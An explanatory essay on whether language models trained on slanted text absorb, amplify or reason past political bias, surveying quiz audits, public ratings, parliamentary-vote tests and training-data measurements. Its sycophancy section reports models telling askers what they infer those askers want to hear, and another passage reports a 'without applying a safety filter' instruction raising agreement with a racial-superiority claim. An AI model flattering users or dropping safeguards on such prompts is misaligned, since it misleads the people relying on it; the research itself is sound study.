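# Whether AI systems trained on biased text reinforce ideological distortion or reason objectively

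## What the worry claims, and how a language model is made

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn to write by processing enormous collections of text, much of it from people and organisations with their own aims, such as newspapers with an editorial line, political parties, advertisers, lobby groups and governments. Critics worry that a model picks up the ideological distortions in this material, makes them stronger, and then cannot correct for them by reasoning. Others hope that a model can draw on every side of an argument and weigh the evidence with less of a stake in the outcome than the people who wrote about it.

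The worry combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first, absorption, is that a slant passes from the training text (the corpus) into a model's answers. A slant here means a systematic lean towards one side of a political dispute, whether or not that side is right. The second, amplification, is that the slant is stronger in the answers than in the corpus. The third is that reasoning does not correct the slant.

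Suppose that 60 percent of the articles about a new tax in a training corpus favour it. A model that favours the tax in 60 percent of its answers has only absorbed that lean, while one that favours it in 95 percent has amplified it. Neither figure predicts how the model will respond if someone gives it good evidence that the tax failed and lets it work through the problem. It might change its answer at once or find reasons to keep the old one.

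So each claim needs its own evidence. A researcher can test for absorption by changing the training text and checking whether the model's answers change. Amplification is harder to establish, because the researcher has to measure bias in the text and in the answers on the same scale. To test for reasoning, the researcher can compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning, or before and after the model sees new evidence.

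### From a collection of text to a chatbot

Developers begin by gathering text from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out material they judge harmful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They then start pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model consists of adjustable numbers called weights. Software feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

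*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models and their training data. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. The team's own software generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text, so a model no longer learns only from what people wrote.

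Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3, a base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how such a line would continue on a random webpage.

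Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version of the process. Hired raters wrote example answers to customers' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers. The raters also ranked several outputs for the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward in a further round of training. Post-training took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining, yet raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

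A small amount of training late in the process can change much of what a user sees. It can also be a second source of slant. OpenAI acknowledged that its procedure fits a model to the preferences of the raters and of the researchers who instruct them, and that training in English had tilted the result towards the cultural values of English speakers.

Much recent post-training replaces the rater with an automatic check, which works where an answer is plainly right or wrong. No such check exists for questions like whether abortion should be legal. The *K2-Horizon* team used verifiers to train separate versions of its largest model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, scoring each outcome, and then merged the versions.

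After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt, which is usually the user's question together with instructions from the company that runs the service. The prompt does not change the weights. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt's wording or language can change the answer. Many current systems also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The worry's last claim is about this reasoning. Companies also add web search and content filters, so a chatbot's ideological lean may come from these additions rather than the model.

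### Why prediction rewards matching the text

Pretraining scores a model on one thing, the probability it gave to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: small when the model expected the token, large when it did not. Go back to the tax. Say that in 60 percent of the articles the sentence "The new tax has been a" continues with "success", and in 40 percent with "failure". If the model gives "success" the probability p, its average penalty is

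L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

and a little calculus puts the minimum at p = 0.6. Whether the tax in fact succeeded appears nowhere in the formula. Had it failed disastrously while the articles stayed the same, the best prediction would still be 0.6.

The probability depends on context, so the model may give a higher probability to one word after the masthead of a left-wing magazine and to the other after that of a right-wing magazine. A base model is therefore more like a record of who tends to write what than a single opinion about the tax. The output also depends on how the chatbot's operator sets it to choose words. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "success" every time. A 60 percent lean in the text then becomes 100 percent in the output with no further training, even if the model's probabilities match the text perfectly.

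*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts the general point in statistical terms. A base model estimates the distribution of its corpus, and a real corpus contains errors and half-truths. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would be a poor estimate of how people write. Kalai and colleagues also prove that fitting a distribution produces some errors even when the corpus contains none, so a chatbot's falsehoods are not always evidence of a biased source. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it can't work out the date from anything else about the person.

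Training a model to predict text indirectly favors accuracy. Accurate statements tend to fit with one another, and a model that has learned how arithmetic or geography works will predict many documents better than one that has not. How much this helps against a popular falsehood depends on how consistent the errors in the corpus are with one another. Post-training can also help. OpenAI found that its post-trained models repeated fewer of the falsehoods common in human writing than GPT-3 did.

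### Bias and objectivity

People use "bias" to mean at least four things. It can mean a statistical imbalance, such as a corpus mentioning female nurses far more often than male ones. It can mean political slant. It can mean factual distortion, a systematic departure from what the evidence supports. Or it can mean unequal treatment, such as a chatbot writing a warm tribute to one party's leader but declining to write one for the other's.

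Any one of these can easily occur without the others. The imbalance about nurses may accurately reflect who works in nursing. A chatbot can treat both parties with equal courtesy and still be wrong about the unemployment rate, or get every figure right but refuse jokes about only one party.

They can also occur together. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four models, tested how favourably each rated various world leaders and whether it agreed with false stories about them. OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek tended to agree more with falsehoods that glorified a leader when they rated that leader more favourably. The link was weaker for falsehoods that attacked a leader, perhaps because developers' safeguards against abusive content catch those. A lean in attitude can therefore become an error of fact, but researchers have to check whether it has.

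"Objectivity" can also mean accuracy, neutrality on questions of value, or responsiveness to evidence. Responsiveness means changing one's conclusions when the evidence changes, by about as much as the evidence warrants, whichever side gains. A model that had memorised the right answers could be accurate without being responsive. People disagree about which of these a developer should aim for, and much of the disagreement comes from having different questions in mind.

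The temperature record shows that the climate has warmed, so a model that answered halfway between yes and no for the sake of balance would distort the facts. But if one party's supporters deny the warming more often than the other's, a test that measures slant by counting agreement with each party will record the accurate answer as slanted.

No measurement settles whether abortion should be legal. A model that argues for one side whenever the subject comes up has a slant, but that is not a factual mistake, as misstating the law or the medical risks would be. It is reasonable to ask for neutrality on such questions of value, and one practical way to check for it is to request an essay for legal abortion and another against it, then compare the effort that goes into each.

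Whether a minimum wage helps the poor is partly a question of fact and partly a question of values. The effect of a particular increase on pay, hours, jobs and prices is a matter of fact, though economists have long disagreed about it. Even if they agreed that most low-paid workers gained while a few lost their jobs, someone would still have to decide whether that counts as helping the poor. A model's answer can imply a judgment on this without stating it, depending on whose income it reports. Responsiveness to evidence matters most on questions like this. A careful study that finds large job losses and an equally careful one that finds none should each shift the model's view of the facts. If only one of them does, something is wrong, even though nobody can say for certain what the right answer is.

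### Where the worry came from

The fear that machines pick up human prejudice from text is older than chatbots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) gave the best-known early demonstration of this effect in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) computed from the words that appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. They used existing embeddings computed from a web corpus of 840 billion tokens.

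Psychologists have a test of unconscious association that times how quickly people pair, say, names of flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with closeness between lists of numbers, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, the association is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

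They compared flowers with insects by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. This effect size cannot exceed 2. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and typically European-American names scored as more pleasant than typically African-American ones, at 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, at 1.81. Every human association they tested appeared in the embeddings.

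They also compared the gender associations of 50 occupations with American employment statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job. The same method had recovered both a racial prejudice and a fairly accurate picture of the labour market, and nothing in the numbers distinguished the two. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) wrote that "bias is the regularities discovered". Some readers took the accurate results as a sign that the prejudices might be accurate too. Bryson (2017) answered with a finding from the human version of the test, in which Korean Americans linked Japanese names with unpleasant words and Japanese Americans did the same with Korean names. Both groups can hardly be right about each other, and the association depends on who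 is making it.

This is strong evidence for absorption, at least of everyday social associations. It is less relevant to the rest of the worry, because an embedding has no post-training and does not reason, and associations between names and pleasant words are quite different from a view on taxation. Caliskan and colleagues note that embeddings bring out associations much more strongly than raw counts of neighbouring words, but this concerns how well the tool detects a signal. Zhao and others, cited in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), gave clearer early evidence of amplification in their work on images. They found that models trained on gender-biased datasets showed more gender bias than the datasets did.

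Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the argument to large language models and from stereotypes to world views. They start with who writes the web. OpenAI chose the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and filtering removes the writing of others. One widely used corpus dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which would have removed a good deal of ordinary writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues conclude that dominant views are overrepresented at every step and that models risk amplifying them. They also worry about "value-lock", in which a model trained once on old text keeps repeating attitudes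 that a social movement has since changed.

Much of this argument infers which views end up in the corpus from who takes part. The inference is reasonable, but surveys of Reddit's users do not measure the politics of a training set, and Bender and colleagues themselves point out that nobody had measured what else the filters removed. Their most sweeping claim is that language models learn only the form of language and have no access to meaning. If that were true, it would be natural to doubt that a model could ever correct a slant by reasoning. The claim has held up poorly as a forecast of what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 reasoning systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But in mathematics a checker can verify each step, and we cannot infer from that success how the same systems handle questions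 about the minimum wage.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, challenge the idea that bias comes from the data. They trace the idea to these two papers and test it on imagined disputes between countries, using seven pairs of base and post-trained models. Six base models were close to neutral, and in those six the differences in how favourably the model treated each country grew after post-training. They concede that the base models may still hold preferences that a multiple-choice question fails to draw out.

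## How political slant is measured and what recent tests find

Bladon and Bent's doubt about multiple-choice questions applies to much of the research on political slant, because researchers usually place a model on the political spectrum by giving it a quiz written for people. Others ask members of the public to rate a model's answers, have the model vote on real parliamentary motions, or collect the essays and posts it writes on request. Most of these tests find a lean to the left, but they differ on its size, and two prominent tests from 2026 seem to differ on whether it exists.

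### Questionnaires

The most popular quiz is the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, on subjects from globalisation to astrology. Respondents rate each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and receive scores between −10 and +10 on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Chatbots usually land in the libertarian-left quadrant.

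The website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting weights to the resulting scores. Eighteen propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for the social score, so a model's economic position depends heavily on a few answers. A program that always chose the first option, whatever the proposition, would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. Language models have similar habits, favouring certain letters and certain positions in a list.

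Debevc and colleagues tried to average these habits out. They tested eight models in 14 languages, from two families whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model they drew 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer labels, option order and other details, and ran the whole quiz under each one. Instead of taking a single answer, they read off the probability that the model gave to each option and computed the expected score

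C = Σ_q Σ_k p(q,k) · w(q,k)

where p(q,k) is the probability of option k on proposition q, and w(q,k) is the number of points that option contributes.

The larger models still came out libertarian-left. The largest Gemma model favoured that side on 71 percent of the economic propositions and 70 percent of the social ones, where chance would give 50. The smallest Gemma model scored almost exactly 50 percent on both and sat near the middle of the compass. Its answers had no consistent political direction, though its coordinates alone would make it look like the most moderate model in the family. A compass score near zero is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from moderate views, inconsistent answers, or strong opinions that cancel out.

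Changing the language moved the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is modest on a 20-point scale. Whether a model describes a particular government more kindly in that government's language is a separate question. Some instructions had larger effects. One version of the prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", which in chat raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Debevc and colleagues were following up *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), in which Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues questioned how robust such results were. The averages suggest that the scores do vary, but that in the larger models they vary around a left-leaning position.

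It is less clear what the social axis measures. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Compass and two other quizzes, ten times each, and found 96.3 percent of them in the libertarian-left quarter. One of the other quizzes, SapplyValues, scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism. Across the models, the Compass's social score barely correlated with the authority scale (0.05) but correlated fairly strongly with the progressivism scale (−0.64). A model that the Compass labels libertarian may therefore be socially liberal without particularly objecting to a powerful state.

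### Who the model thinks is asking

Language models also tend to give the answer they infer the user wants, a tendency known as sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that this distorts the quiz results. A model given a list of multiple-choice political questions may infer that a researcher is testing it and tailor its answers to that researcher.

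Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on the Compass, a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Pew has Americans' answers to the survey questions, so they could check whether each model answered more like Democrats or more like Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and Democrats split evenly between the first two while Republicans split evenly between the last two. A model that always picks the second option is 0.5 steps from the Democrats and 1.5 from the Republicans. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.17 and 0.5.

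When the prompt gave no hint of who was asking, all six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most questions, and on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. When Törnberg and Schimmel put a sentence before each question in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the models moved about eight times as far to the right as to the left.

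Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treated the anonymous asker as someone who wanted a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe that person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of 353 replies. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess which option the asker hoped to hear on 30 especially partisan questions. The models chose the Democratic option 75 percent of the time when told nothing about the asker, 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one.

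The result for conservative askers is large and appears in every model, but the explanation is less certain. A left-leaning model might treat unknown askers as left-leaning by default, so its guess about the asker could be a result of its lean rather than the cause. Some models may also have treated the sentence as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly played some part. They reply that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models with a fixed ideology should have resisted the change. But if all six models end up giving similar conservative answers, those that started further left must have moved further, whatever the reason.

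A smaller experiment in the same paper seems more informative. Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as one of three non-academics: a student with civics homework, an ordinary American, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. If the lean were mostly deference to a left-leaning researcher, it should have shrunk considerably. The student introduction made practically no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as introducing the asker as a conservative Republican did. Users who never mention their politics will probably get answers with close to the lean that the quizzes record, though those who say they are conservative may get the opposite lean.

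### Asking the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested whether ordinary people see a political slant in the kind of answer they might actually receive from a model, rather than in multiple-choice replies to 62 propositions. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. They then showed the answers to Americans without naming the models and asked them to compare the answers' slant head to head. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

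*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven of them. OpenAI's models had the greatest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the least. Models from xAI, which Elon Musk founded partly as an alternative to what he regards as politically correct AI, had the second greatest.

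The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because a slant that only Republicans perceived might have reflected their own politics. People with opposite politics could still agree in calling an accurate answer biased, and Hall concedes that what users find neutral may not be correct. That problem is smaller here than it would be for a question about the climate record, since many of the questions depend on values. One model from Alibaba argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty because everyone deserves a second chance, and both supporters and opponents of the death penalty can see that it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

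When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance, the answers used more words like "complex" and "balance", and people rated them as less biased and of higher quality. The effect on perceived bias was strongest among Republicans. Part of this effect may come from a change of tone. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer the Compass as a centrist, it gave milder answers but kept much the same opinions. The share of economic propositions on which it chose one of the two extreme options fell from 61 to 21 percent, while the share on which it took a left-wing position fell only from 71 to 64 percent. On social questions, the left-wing share did not fall. The instruction and the test were different, but the result is a reason to be careful about treating a drop in perceived slant as a drop in actual slant. On the death penalty, however, Google's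 model both softened its language and set out strong arguments from both sides.

### Votes in real parliaments

A quiz author chooses which propositions to include, and that choice can tilt the result. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoided the problem by using motions on which politicians had already voted: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They cut each motion's preamble, because it often contains persuasive language, and told the model to vote for or against what remained. On the Spanish motions, it could also abstain.

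Chen and colleagues then used expert ratings of European parties to turn thousands of votes into political positions. Political scientists regularly rate these parties on two scales, one running from economic left to right and the other from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Chen and colleagues coded each party's votes as +1 or −1 and used a regression to find which voting patterns were associated with the experts' ratings. They then applied the same regression to a model's votes to place it on the two scales. As a check, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes, which recovered between 81 and 97 percent of the variation.

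In all three countries the models clustered around the centre-left on economics, far from the conservative and far-right parties. In Norway they were close to the Labour Party and its neighbours on the left, and in Spain the parties closest to them included the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties. Chen and colleagues describe the models' social values as liberal and progressive, which fits Norway better than the Netherlands. On the Dutch social scale, the progressive parties score around 1 or 2 and the models 5 or 6, near the Christian Democrats. The study also tested whether the models treated parties equally and found a bias against right-conservative parties in all three countries.

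The map is itself distorted, because it rests on nine to fifteen parties per country and parties vote for reasons that a model doesn't have. A governing party, for instance, may vote down an opposition motion it agrees with. Most of the models were also small and old for 2026. They either had 7 to 9 billion weights or were early products such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Debevc and colleagues found that small models answer political propositions less consistently than large ones, so some of the apparent moderation in the Netherlands could be noise. The test is worth repeating on current systems, and new parliamentary votes make that possible.

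### Free writing in Sweden and the United States

The two results that seem to conflict both come from asking models to write. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology tested versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). The researchers prompted the six models in Swedish with 77 kinds of writing task, such as essays, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 campaign issues. They classified each of the roughly 148,000 resulting texts as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed, and compared the results with the positions of the parties in parliament.

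Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no model clearly favoured any one party and that most were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts. xAI's Grok was the exception, differing from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Musk's stated wish to bring the model closer to his own views.

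Three months earlier, the Washington Post had published a seemingly opposite finding. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to six current models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter read the answers and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

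The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other scores. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, Anthropic's Claude in 43 percent and Grok in 40 percent. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50 percent. With about 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer. But Schaul asked every question five times and found the proportions fairly stable, though OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context.

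Differences in model version can't fully explain why the Swedish test and the Post's disagree. The versions did differ for some companies, but both tests used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was the second most left-leaning model in the Post's test and unremarkable in the Swedish one.

The location of the political centre probably explains much of the difference between the American and Swedish results. DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support, so the Post counted the answer as left-leaning. No party in Sweden's parliament wants to bring back the death penalty, so the same answer wouldn't show which Swedish party the model resembled. Single-payer health care divides Democrats from Republicans, while Swedes of nearly every political persuasion take tax-funded health care for granted. A model could therefore give the same answers in both countries and be left of centre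 in the United States but in the middle in Sweden. Earlier American work supports this reading. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) also studied writing assistance, using millions of realistic prompts, and found that the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Paul Röttger also worked on the Swedish study.

The task also affects the slant a test finds. A thirty-word answer has room for little more than one argument, so a model with a mild preference may leave out the other side altogether, while an essay has room for both. Some of the Swedish tasks told the model which side to argue, and the models largely complied. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of preference. It had five models choose between pairs of countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with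 no task at all. On subjective questions, such as which country has "better vibes", the gap between how the models ranked richer and poorer regions changed by an average of 1.9 places from one task to another. On factual questions, such as life expectancy, it changed by only 0.4. With no task, every model ranked richer countries more favourably than it did on average across the five conditions, so the answer to a bare question is not typical.

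The two tests also used different scoring. The Post counted one-sided answers, whereas the Swedish team compared a model's positions with those of whole parties. A model that took a left-wing position on schools and a right-wing position on crime would have two one-sided answers under the Post's method but could still land in the middle of the Swedish team's map. Balance is not always desirable, either. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, and the Post counted that as presenting both sides. The Decoder similarly objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

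The two tests do agree about Grok, which gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test and differed from the others in the Swedish one. This seems to be a recent change, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters put xAI's models among the most left-leaning in 2025. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots on political quizzes and also identified Grok as the one that had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. But the 2025 raters scored DeepSeek's models close to neutral on average, on the same questions that made DeepSeek look so one-sided a year later. The later test used a newer model, shorter answers and a reporter as the judge, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes.

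Outside the United States, the label "left" may be a poor guide to what a model will do. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models how 36,300 invented voters should vote in Japan's 2026 election. When the voter held left-leaning views, all five converged on the Communist Party. An American audit that placed these models near the Democrats would not have predicted that advice. The voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by no more than 7.

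### Does a lean mean distorted judgment?

People worry about left-leaning models partly because they expect them to misjudge things as a partisan might. To test this, Sakhawat and colleagues showed their 26 models the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 news articles and asked them to rate each article on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. They used ratings from Ground News, a service that combines the assessments of several media monitors, as the correct answers.

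The models rated articles 0.26 points too far left on average, and they recognised 19 percent of the far-left articles but only 2 percent of the far-right ones. However, a model's economic position on the quizzes barely predicted its errors on economic news. The correlation was 0.065, so position accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in error.

These models also placed neutral articles too far to the left. A left-wing reader would be expected to make the opposite mistake, because psychologists have found that committed partisans tend to see neutral coverage as hostile to their own side.

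This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nearly all the models sat in the same quarter of the compass, which makes it hard to measure the effects of political position. With only 26 models, the test could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3. It also left out social issues, where the models' lean may matter more. The reference ratings are themselves opinions about the press, so a model that disagrees with them hasn't necessarily made a factual error.

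Debevc and colleagues addressed the lack of variety by having each of their eight models play a libertarian, an authoritarian, a leftist and other political roles while deciding whether a text was hate speech. Roles that moved a model several points on the Compass had much less effect on these decisions. The political role, the wording of the role and the surrounding context each shifted the estimated probability of hate speech by 0.02 to 0.14. A shift near the top of that range would change the verdict on a borderline post. But a model's score on a political quiz is a poor substitute for directly testing the judgment one cares about, or for testing even-handedness, which companies do by sending matching requests from opposite political sides.

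The lean is well established on American questions because the methods that find it have different weaknesses. The order of the options can affect a quiz result, but it cannot affect a Democrat who is comparing two paragraphs about school vouchers. That person's opinions can affect the comparison, but not the probabilities that Debevc and colleagues read directly from a model. The size of the lean is much less certain, because points on the Compass cannot be converted into a percentage of one-sided answers, and the zero on each scale depends on the country and on who seems to be asking. All of these tests also examine only the finished model, so they cannot show whether it absorbed its lean from the corpus, amplified it or acquired it in post-training.

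## How slant in the training text passes into a model

To find out where a model's slant came from, researchers need its training text, which most companies don't publish. They can instead study the few models whose training text is public, train a model on text they choose, or look for traces of particular documents in a commercial chatbot's answers. Each method relies on the way pretraining turns the frequency of a claim into a probability.

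### From shares of text to probabilities

For a model with weights θ, the penalty from the earlier tax example becomes an average over all T tokens of the corpus:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it.

A corpus might contain 1,000 documents that each include one of two sentences about the leader of a small country, "The president is honest" or "The president is corrupt". The first sentence appears in 90 of the 100 documents in the country's own language and in 180 of the 900 in English. A model that ignored the language would do best by giving "honest" a probability of 0.27, its share across all the documents. But the earlier tokens show which language a document is in, so a model can use them to give "honest" a probability of 0.9 in the local language and 0.2 in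 English. This cuts the average penalty at that word from 0.58 to 0.48 (using natural logarithms). The model will then tend to give opposite answers in the two languages, and both are correct by the standard of its training.

Training approaches these values gradually. The model computes a raw score z for "honest", which a standard function converts into a probability p. If q is the share of documents in the local language that use the word, each adjustment moves z, on average, by an amount proportional to q − p, so the average change is zero once p equals q. If the government has newspapers print another 400 articles calling the president honest, q rises from 90 of 100 to 490 of 500, and the best probability rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If censors then delete the ten critical documents, both reach 1.

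Developers remove duplicates from training text, which reduces the influence of copied text but leaves the same message in different words. A model also uses the same weights for every language, so a slant learned from text in one language can affect its answers in another.

### What open training sets contain

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political slant of six public datasets. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose corpora barely overlap. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and examined between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled every document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the researchers used Gemma's label when the two disagreed.

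| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
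| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, post-training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 94 to 98 percent of the documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. The small political share can still matter a great deal. When someone asks a chatbot about immigration, documents about immigration help it predict the next word far more than the millions of recipes and product pages do.

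Ceron and colleagues checked the labels against human judgments of 2,923 American news articles. The two models found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from OLMo's own corpus, the models found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Since the models missed left-leaning documents more often, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

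False alarms are harder to assess. In the news test, the models gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. The rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, because only about 6 percent of Dolma 3 received a political label. But a false-alarm rate of just 1 percent would account for nearly a sixth of those labels, and nobody knows whether such errors would skew left or right. Ceron and colleagues also looked up the known leanings of the news sites in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, a check that needs no classifier. Left-leaning outlets again supplied more of the articles than right-leaning ones, which supports the direction of the result.

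The ratios measure slant, not distortion, and they don't show how the two sides differed in subject matter. Left- and right-leaning documents both covered the federal government and relations with China, but the left-leaning ones gave more attention to minority rights, renewable energy and housing, and the right-leaning ones to taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets with the models trained on them. They scored each dataset on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, with the formula

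stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The models were scored on their answers to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, with 2,160 answers to each statement across many wordings. The correlation between a model's scores and a dataset's scores averaged 0.88 over seven pairings. It ran from 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of OLMo and was 0.88 for Falcon. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

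Each of these correlations is imprecise because it rests on eight points, one per issue. Falcon's 95 percent confidence interval, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A high correlation does show that the model tends to lean most heavily in a given direction on the same issues as the documents. It cannot show amplification, because doubling all the model's scores would leave the correlation unchanged. It also can't show that a model got its views from its own corpus. The four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's corpus nearly as well as Falcon's own.

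OLMo's base model already leaned in the same directions as its post-trained versions, so post-training can't have created the whole pattern. The base model's answers were weaker and less consistent, which may help explain why most of Bladon and Bent's base models looked neutral.

### Scripted news in Chinese training text

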